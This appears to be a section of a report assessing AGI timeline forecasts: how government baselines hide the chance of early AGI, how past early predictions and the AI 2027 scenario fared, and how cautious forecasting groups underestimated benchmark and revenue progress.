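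### What baselines and scenarios leave out

Governments often plan around a baseline, a single projection against which they compare policies. A baseline can leave out early AGI even if the people who produce it think early AGI is quite possible.

Suppose a finance ministry's economists think there is an 85% chance that the economy will grow by 2% a year for the next decade, and a 15% chance that advanced AI will raise this to 5%. After ten years, the economy will be 22% larger in the first case and 63% larger in the second. If the ministry publishes the most likely outcome, or the median, its baseline will show 22% growth, the same as if its economists thought AI would have no effect.

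Publishing the average, 28%, wouldn't help much. It looks like slightly better growth than usual and is far from what anyone expects if AI takes off. A department that planned its tax revenue or unemployment support around 28% would be unprepared for 63%.

Scenarios avoid this problem by describing several futures separately. But a set of scenarios is a forecast distribution only if each one has a probability, and when none are given, readers may supply their own. Given four scenarios, from "progress stalls" to "progress accelerates", one reader might assume that each has a 25% chance, while another might treat the middle two as the real forecast and ignore the others. If "progress stalls" were then split into two scenarios, the first reader would lower the chance of acceleration from 25% to 20% without any new evidence about AI.

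Officials have good reasons to work this way. Two departments can compare the costs of their policies only if they start from the same assumptions, and a baseline that changed with every new AI model would be useless for that. Scenarios let a government test whether a plan would survive a surprise without first agreeing on how likely the surprise is. Any probability of AGI would also rest on weak evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, ESPAI's own report, says that the survey's respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting, and that their predictions aren't "a reliable guide to objective truth".

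These are good arguments for using a baseline in routine budgeting, but weaker ones for leaving out probabilities altogether. In the FAQ, Grace points out that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. A government that prepares only for its baseline is acting as if other outcomes were too unlikely to matter. AI Impacts would rather have rough estimates from many well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision, though Grace adds that the exact numbers deserve little trust.

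A government could keep its baseline and scenarios and still report how likely early AGI is, for instance by printing several outside groups' forecasts, with their definitions and dates, next to its fastest scenario. The forecasts of LEAP's experts imply a chance below 20% of AGI by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecasters give between 25% and 50%. Officials wouldn't have to decide which group is right, and readers would see that neither treats AGI by 2030 as negligible, though "below 20%" could still mean a small chance.

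## Have people who predicted early dates been wrong too often?

People have been promising AGI for decades. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics and the Turing Award, wrote in *The New Science of Management Decision* that machines would be capable, "within 20 years, of doing any work that a man can do". If people who predicted early dates have always been wrong, perhaps we should discount those who predict them now.

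### What the old predictions can show

Many of the people at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which founded AI as a field, also expected machines as intelligent as humans within a generation. The online list *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* includes Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. As its title suggests, the list covers only predictions that were too optimistic, so it would leave out things that happened sooner than people expected.

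Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, worked more systematically, analyzing 95 predictions that gave a date for AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts contradicted one another considerably, and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like old predictions that had already failed. If people say "about twenty years" in every decade, we learn nothing from their answers about when AI will arrive.

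Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the mistaken finding about experts came from an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* notes that Armstrong and Sotala's public dataset doesn't separate experts from non-experts. The correction doesn't affect the 15-to-25-year cluster.

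The cluster has a different weakness in that people who make public predictions are unusual. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. His results suggest most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, yet Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as one prediction. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* compares surveys with public statements by similar people and finds survey dates up to 23 years later. The author calls the comparison quick, but the gap could plausibly arise because few people write books about exciting developments they expect to be far off.

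Counting failed forecasts also can't show that people who predict early dates have worse judgment than people who predict late ones, because only the early dates have had a chance to fail. Until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must be wrong, and no forecast can yet have turned out too late. Someone looking back from the year before AGI arrives will see the same unbroken run of failures that we see now.

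The record of failed early predictions shows that eminent researchers can be wrong by decades about their own field. Seventy years without AGI is also a reason to start with a low estimate of the chance that it arrives in any given year, and to want specific evidence before raising that estimate.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, asks whether we should correct today's views for patterns in earlier predictions. To do that properly, we would need to know how confident the earlier forecasters were, but Simon gave no probability. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that long-range forecasts on other subjects are also often too imprecise to judge for accuracy.

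If people say "about twenty years" when they don't know, that habit now casts the most doubt on the cautious groups' forecasts. In 2024, the researchers ESPAI surveyed put HLMI 18 years away, and the conditional medians of LEAP's superforecasters and experts are 21 and 24 years away. The company leaders who expect AGI in two to five years are well outside that range. The habit is only weak evidence against the surveys, since ESPAI's figure was 45 years in 2016, but it is no stronger as evidence against short timelines.

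### Claims by company leaders

Recent claims by company leaders are easier to check because they named dates only months ahead. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent forecasts, had graded five predictions by September 2026. It marked four as missed, including one each by Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

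Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". "Probably" suggests more than 50%, but he gave no figure. On a strict reading he was wrong, because at the end of 2025 people could still do many things that no AI could. *2025 in AI predictions* grades the claim "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The claim is true only if "smarter" means something like "more broadly knowledgeable", which chatbots already were when Musk made it, so on that reading he predicted no change.

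Even in competition mathematics, one of AI's best subjects that year, Google DeepMind's system scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That was the cutoff for a gold medal, so every human gold medallist scored at least as high.

In March 2025 Amodei said he thought that in "three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that within a year it might be writing essentially all of it. He gave no probability either. The claim failed in September 2025 if he meant all code written everywhere, but he may only have been early if he meant code at AI companies like his own. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated speed-up in coding from AI rose from 1.25 times to about 4 times in the seven months to April 2026.

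Those surveys also suggest that the share of code written by AI is a poor thing to forecast. The 90% forecast could come true and programmers' work could still go only slightly faster, if they spent most of their day deciding what to ask the AI for and checking its output.

Altman wrote in January 2025 that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies". (An agent is an AI that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.) On a strict reading, this prediction failed too, since OpenAI's own general-purpose agent struggled to attract users. A lenient reader could point to coding agents. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a September 2025 report that one coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $500 million a year at its current rate and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.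 But Altman wrote "may", which is compatible with a 20% chance or an 80% one, so marking him wrong requires reading "may" as "will".

The site's method causes a similar problem with an older claim. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists rose, by 17% in one count. That rise suggests the training advice was bad, but it doesn't measure how well software reads scans, which is what Hinton forecast.

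The one success among the five was also an early forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had bet the researcher Paul Christiano that an AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025. One success in five is a poor score, but the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, so we can't use the score to judge how often early forecasters in general are wrong.

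A more important example is Anthropic's public prediction of "powerful AI", comparable to a country of highly intelligent people, by early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, complains that nobody can tell what probability the company means, because some of its statements, such as "we expect", sound like more than 50% and others sound weaker. He gives the prediction about a 6% chance and expects it to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. By early 2027, he instead expects AI that perhaps doubles the speed of research engineering at the leading companies and usually succeeds at tasks that would take a skilled engineer there a full working day. If Anthropic published its forecast in the same form, we could learn much more from the result.

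### Why AI 2027 was set in 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company that automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. They based the scenario on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It also contains many checkable predictions along the way, so it is the best-documented case of an early date.

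When the project began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, while Eli Lifland, who wrote the first draft, had a median of 2038. By publication in April 2025 their medians were 2028 and 2031, so the scenario was set earlier than both. Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that moving the events by even a year would have taken a lot of rewriting. Everyone on the team still thought 2027 was the most likely year or close to it. They had also agreed that the scenario should represent the view of Kokotajlo, the project's leader, rather than a compromise.

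Writing a scenario step by step also tends to produce an early date. Lifland gives the example of a shocking event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will always leave it out, even though it has about an even chance of happening within two years. Such a writer will also include too few delays, because no particular lawsuit, power shortage or failed training run is likely in a given month.

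### The argument over the title

Critics on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum thought the title "AI 2027" would do harm. One said it would win attention in the short term but lose credibility in 2027. Another argued that most people can't use a 10% chance of disaster and will round it to "it won't happen" or "it will", so a vivid story with a date makes them expect those events on that date. A third found it slightly disingenuous to use the most likely year when the authors' median forecasts were 2028 and 2031.

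Kokotajlo answered that he had believed the timeline was that short, and that a footnote on the front page had said the medians were somewhat longer. A co-author thought choosing the mode was fair as long as it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the team was open about it. He also said he could reasonably have pushed for a date between Kokotajlo's and his own. Kokotajlo said the team would probably have changed the title if the first critic had objected before publication. Of the titles he liked at the time, he now thinks only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better.

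The critics seem mostly right about the title, but that doesn't mean the forecast was overconfident. Few readers look at footnotes, and the authors didn't add a plain statement about their medians to the front page until November 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's announcement of the project, had a more accurate subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". When the medians moved, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although the article noted that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. The authors' defenders reply that a duller title would have reached fewer people, which is probably true but doesn't show that readers understood the title.

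### How its predictions for 2025 turned out

In early 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in the scenario. Overall, they estimated that progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
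| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how AI Futures Project combined its results. It first averaged within categories, such as computing power or revenue, and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group rejected those figures because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where events had mostly gone as predicted. It is reassuring that the group chose the method that gave it a lower score, since it was grading its own predictions.

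Even on a single measure, whether AI progress has kept pace with a forecast can depend on which version of the forecast is used. The length of coding task that AI completes with 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical 2025 model run that matched the scenario, but 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error.

The authors convert the pace into dates by lengthening the rest of the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, which begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the speed, those figures become about 32 and 51 months, so the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

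This calculation assumes that the scenario has the right events and is wrong only about their speed. The predictions for 2025 can't test that assumption, because they covered better coding tools, larger data centres and higher revenue, which many people who think the later leap is fantasy also expected.

In mid-2026 the group graded itself again and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. At a 75% pace, full automation of coding would come in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The second grade left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, so the two grades aren't directly comparable, and part of the apparent improvement may come from dropping a bad result. The group also admitted some clear misses for 2026. The scenario had China merging its leading AI projects by then, which as far as the group knows hasn't happened, and it had the public paying more attention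 to AI than showed up in the survey the group had chosen as a measure.

Kokotajlo had already published a forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. He and his colleagues count the export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million among its successes. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected the chip controls in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came earlier, in late 2022. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not happen. His co-authors are sympathetic judges, but he has not always expected things too soon.

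### How much a missed date proves

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 10%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 1.8 to 1, because the second gave that result a 90% chance and the first gave it 50%. If AGI does arrive, the evidence favours the first by 5 to 1, the ratio of 50% to 10%.

| Chance the forecaster gave | If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2030, the odds favour the 10% forecaster by | If it does arrive, they favour this forecaster by |
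|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 95% | 18 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 |

Someone who trusted the 50% and 10% forecasters equally should give the 10% forecaster about 64% of their trust if AGI doesn't arrive by the forecast date. That is a modest change, though many people would treat the miss as a humiliation. With a 95% forecaster in place of the 50% one, the same miss should raise the 10% forecaster's share to about 95%.

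The same calculation applies to predictions that have already failed. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews a claim by Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did. McLau had therefore given a 40% chance to what happened, while someone who had said 5% would have given it 95%, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1 against him. We can't do this calculation for Musk, Amodei or Altman.

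Small penalties add up if a forecaster keeps missing. If one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the next few years and repeats that forecast after each miss, while a rival always says 10%, each miss shifts the odds towards the rival by a factor of 1.8. After five misses, that comes to about 19 to 1, which is about as damaging as one miss at 95%. Five people who each miss once count for less, because forecasters share so much of their evidence.

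If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that will be only weak evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast, though newspapers will probably run stories about the failure of AI 2027. His median at publication was in 2028, so he gave arrival by the end of 2027 less than a 50% chance. Even someone who thought arrival by then was impossible would have given the correct outcome at most twice the probability he did.

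### Named years, full forecasts and moving dates

Predictions that name a year have a bad record. Simon and Musk missed theirs, and Amodei's was at best early. None of them gave a probability, so we can't say how overconfident they were, and an executive naming another year isn't a good reason to change a forecast much.

Full probability distributions for AGI's arrival have hardly been tested. None of the early ones in this report has yet reached the date by which its author was 90% or 95% sure AGI would have arrived. The closest thing to a test is a comparison of AI 2027 with actual progress in 2025, which suggests that theَ scenario was somewhat too fast. This is evidence of bias toward early dates, but only weak evidence about whether the forecasters' distributions were too narrow.

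The third complaint, that forecasters keep moving the date, needs the longer history that AI Futures Project has published.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, first half for Kokotajlo and July for Lifland | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
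| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

During 2025 Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later, so his expected wait doubled from two and a half years to five. If that happened every year, his predicted date for AGI would keep getting further away. But in November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that AI would reach a "point of no return" by 2030. That is not quite the same event as AGI, but his date is close to what it was in 2020, and the wait has halved. Lifland's forecast moved much more, almost entirely towards earlier dates.

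Some forecasts move later without the forecaster having made a mistake. Forecaster B's median did so even though his hazard rate stayed at 3.9%. A forecaster should expect his probability for a fixed date to stay the same on average. B begins with a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. If 2027 passes without AGI, that falls to 11%, and if AGI arrives in 2027, it jumps to 100%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 15%, so B has done nothing wrong even though his probability will fall in most years. It is fair to criticize a forecaster for slipping dates only if his probability falls faster than this for many years, because that would mean he had ignored an obvious lesson.

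In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave specific reasons for moving their forecasts to later dates. Kokotajlo was persuaded by an argument, partly Lifland's, about the gaps between doing well on tests and doing real work, and his intuitions had shifted as the gains from larger training runs slowed. Lifland corrected errors in their model and took account of a trial in which AI tools had slowed programmers down. In 2026, both moved their forecasts to earlier dates, which FutureSearch attributes to rapid progress at Anthropic.

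These forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, which counts against the charge that they always push the date back. But it raises the worry that they react too strongly to recent news. FutureSearch links the swings in other forecasters' dates to which AI companies were prominent at the time. If a few months of good news regularly reverse the changes forecasters made after a few months of bad news, they should have changed their dates less each time.

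Musk also moved his date after 2025 passed without an AI smarter than any human, and he now predicts AGI by the end of 2026. He still hasn't attached a probability, so if he is wrong again, we won't be able to tell how much the two misses should count.

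## Have cautious forecasters underestimated AI progress?

Forecasters who expect AGI late have also made predictions that can now be checked. Most of these were about test scores. Since 2022, superforecasters and experts have usually expected AI to do worse than it did, and AI has sometimes reached a result several years earlier than they predicted. It is harder to say how much these errors should change their AGI dates, because AI can win a mathematics medal long before it can do most people's jobs.

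### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar (2023) explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that participants worked through four stages, revising their answers in teams, and that the institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

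By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The probabilities the groups gave to four AI results come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
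|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result, which won Eliezer Yudkowsky his bet, surprised both groups the most. The experts assigned more than twice as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. But the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, so this doesn't show that the experts are better forecasters in general.

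AI experts forecast progress in their field more accurately than superforecasters did, but this may reflect a general optimism about one's own subject that turned out to be right for AI. Climate technology experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

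The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. However, the Forecasting Research Institute points out that such rules tend to do well on rare events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions were about. Educated members of the public did far worse than either group.

### What LEAP's panel expected

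LEAP's panellists began forecasting in 2025, with almost three years of chatbots to learn from. Four of their questions already have a result or something close to one.

FrontierMath is a set of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days, with answers a computer can check. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) tests AI on difficult programming problems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with a standard that superforecasters set in 2024.

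The FrontierMath forecast comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and the programming forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The latest FrontierMath score is from Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Measure | When LEAP asked | Median expert's forecast | Result so far |
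|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | by Feb 2026 | 2030 | Probably level already |

The forecasts missed most clearly on FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of a 90% score or higher for 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The panel was forecasting scores on an older version of the test. Epoch AI, which runs it, released a new version in June 2026 that fixed errors in 42% of the problems, but these corrections seem unlikely to explain a four-year gap.

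The programming result is less impressive than it looks. The hard section had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model that scored 33%, solved five. The best single score had risen fivefold, but the number of problems that at least one AI could solve had risen only from three to five.

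The problems also change over time, and a model might do worse on a newer set. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, though this may be on a different set from the 33% score. By either figure, AI had matched the experts' forecast for 2030 within a few months after they made it.

On METR's measure, the panel has so far underestimated progress only slightly, if at all. The early May result had already passed the public's median forecast of three hours, but not the experts' median or the superforecasters' 3.5 hours. Todd writes that most people expected three hours and that AI reached that level in April, but this rounds down the experts' median.

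Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters' median date for AI to match them on ForecastBench was 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since concluded that several systems have probably matched them.

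Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a reason to play this down, but its objections came from the LEAP panellists. Many of the questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where AI benefits from having more data. The human standard was set in 2024 on different questions. New AI systems take the test every two weeks, so one could pass by luck. Some people who expected AI to win early thought the win wouldn't mean much.

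### The open mathematics problem

The largest apparent error is in ESPAI's December 2024 round. Todd reports that the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October, it claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems.

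Mathematicians haven't formally validated the Navier–Stokes result, and Todd says this could take several years. Until they do, it is too early to conclude from that proof alone that the survey's date was wrong by 28 years. However, the researchers were forecasting the solution of any major open problem. If even a few of the most important other results hold up, the date will have been far too late even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails.

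Todd himself had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. The AI researcher Aidan McLau's 60% forecast for 2025 failed. He would have been about nine months early, though he had named a particular series of OpenAI models.

Other experts forecast much faster progress in mathematics than ESPAI's respondents did. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put a similar question to 277 experts in August and September 2025, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. That question was easier to satisfy than ESPAI's because substantial assistance was enough. ESPAI's respondents expected some other abilities sooner. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in 2023 they gave at least an even chance that by 2028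 AI could build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model.

### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In his view, people would have done well to expect something in six to eighteen months when a leader promised it in six.

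His evidence includes revenue and workplace use as well as test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Even AI 2027, whose other predictions were mostly too fast, predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

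Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, so he could also score his own forecasts. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 40% a year before that. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, which was well above the panel's average but still far too low. His forecast of a six-hour METR horizon seems on track. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

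By his count, three of his five forecasts are within his range and two are much too slow. If he used LEAP's usual range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, about half of the results should fall inside it, so three out of five is close to what we should expect. Some of the five results could still change by the end of the year.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a test as the natural next step after a rise from 2% to 4%, when another doubling, from 10% to 20%, would have been a better guess. By his account, his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

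Todd chose which questions to include, and he had publicly argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that almost everyone underestimated AI progress supports his side. He reports his own misses, and most of the numbers are easy to check. But a sceptic could have picked other questions from the same 18 months and produced a less one-sided list.

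His ranking of the groups also fits the 2022 forecasts better than the 2026 ones. In the tournament, superforecasters assigned much lower probabilities than experts did to all four AI results. This spring, their median forecast on METR's measure was slightly higher than the experts', and on ForecastBench their date was two years earlier than the experts'.

### Forecasts that were right or too fast

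Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he says there hasn't been one. Those forecasts count in favour of the cautious view, though they were easy to get right, since most people who expect AGI in 2030 predicted the same thing.

One survey's forecasts of AI test scores for the end of 2025 have a more balanced record. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish. Epoch AI lists their median forecasts next to the results.

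| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
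| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too high and three were too low. People who expect AGI soon can therefore be well informed about next year's test scores, but their forecasts are not consistently too high or too low. The organisers updated the starting figures partway through, after OpenAI's announcement of a new model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered after that announcement had a much easier question.

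The respondents' largest error was underestimating AI companies' revenue, which grew almost fivefold. Many had assumed that it would keep doubling or tripling each year. Some may have confused annualised revenue with the year's total, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains much.

None of the questions above involves a robot, so someone who thinks that AGI must be able to handle physical objects could accept every result so far and still say that the hard part hasn't started.

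Timing also makes cautious forecasters look worse now than they may in the end. A record score can only go up, so in October a forecast for December can already be too low but can't yet be too high. Likewise, a forecast that something will happen around 2054 can be proved wrong by 2026 only if it happens sooner. AGI forecasts have the opposite problem, because the only ones that can have failed so far are those that were too early. The fairest test uses questions whose fixed date has passed, such as those in the AI Digest survey and the tournament's questions on three test scores. On those, the cautious groups still underestimated AI progress, but the errors were less one-sided than Todd's headline suggests.

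### Too low or too narrow?

A list of medians is not enough to tell whether forecasts missed because they were biased or because their ranges were too narrow. Nicholas Carlini's exercise tests width alone, because he could show, before any question resolved, that his readers' 90% ranges were too narrow. This was true of both enthusiasts and sceptics.

Suppose half of a group give a 90% confidence interval of 20% to 40% for AI's score on a test, and the other half give 60% to 80%. About 90% of those ranges should contain the actual score, but at most half can, so the group is overconfident. We can't tell whether the group as a whole is too optimistic or too pessimistic until the questions resolve.

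The cautious groups' misses on AI look more like bias, because nearly all of them are in the same direction. The AI Digest group missed in both directions, which suggests that its main problem was not a tendency to expect progress to be too slow or too fast. That reading is tentative because there were so few questions.

A forecast can have a very wide range and still be too late. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were asked when a single AI system would be able to pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. Their median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. That range covers 85 years but leaves only about a 5% chance of such a system before 2035. If one appears in the next few years, their forecast will have been too late despite its wide range.

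Anyone who concludes from past underestimates of AI progress that AGI will certainly arrive in 2028 would be overconfident. Carlini's enthusiasts were justified in being more optimistic than his sceptics, but they had no better grounds than the sceptics for such narrow ranges.

### From test scores to AGI dates

In 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that AI would need more than five years to reach a FrontierMath score that it passed in just over one. If AI also learned everything else it must learn almost five times as fast as the experts expect, their conditional AGI date would move from 2050 to about 2031, close to Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast.

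Many arguments for short timelines rely on a weaker version of this crude calculation. They assume that errors in forecasting test scores carry over to forecasts of AGI, and there is little direct evidence for this. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks, but most of the scored questions weren't about AI, and views about risk aren't forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI early gave higher forecasts for the tests than everyone else and were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

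It isn't always clear which AGI forecast to correct. Hadshar reports that the tournament's superforecasters put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists at 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. But in a survey straight after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy to the same degree. The definitions differ, but the second answer is so much lower that many of them probably had no settled view.

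The most obvious objection to the inference is that AI masters tests long before it can do jobs. Epoch AI notes that even RE-Bench, which imitates AI research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Ege Erdil expects AGI decades from now largely because he thinks test scores are a poor guide to how close it is, so he could have predicted every score correctly and still given the same date.

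But forecasters also underestimated how much people would use AI and pay for it. The AI Digest group was among the most bullish, and revenue was still almost twice its forecast. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, which is roughly a thousandth of the world's output, and a company can spend heavily on a tool that helps its staff without being able to replace any of them. Forecasters were also much less wrong about use at work than about mathematics.

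The tournament's four surprises shouldn't count as four separate pieces of evidence. If the results had been independent, the domain experts' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. If a single advance in language models produced all of them, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely result, the Olympiad gold, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%.

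The same tournament shows that this might change a forecast of AGI only slightly. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, and the five domain experts who answered gave 9%. Someone who trusted the two groups equally would have said 5%. The four results favour the experts by about 4 to 1 if the results were closely linked and 65 to 1 if they were independent, which raises the 5% to between 7% and 9%. A higher forecast would need a reason to think that both groups underestimated AI progress.

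Whatever caused forecasters to underestimate AI progress may also bring AGI closer. Their errors are more relevant to AGI if AI in general is improving faster than expected than if the cause is narrower. The biggest underestimates were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but many jobs have no equivalent check. The results so far fit both explanations.

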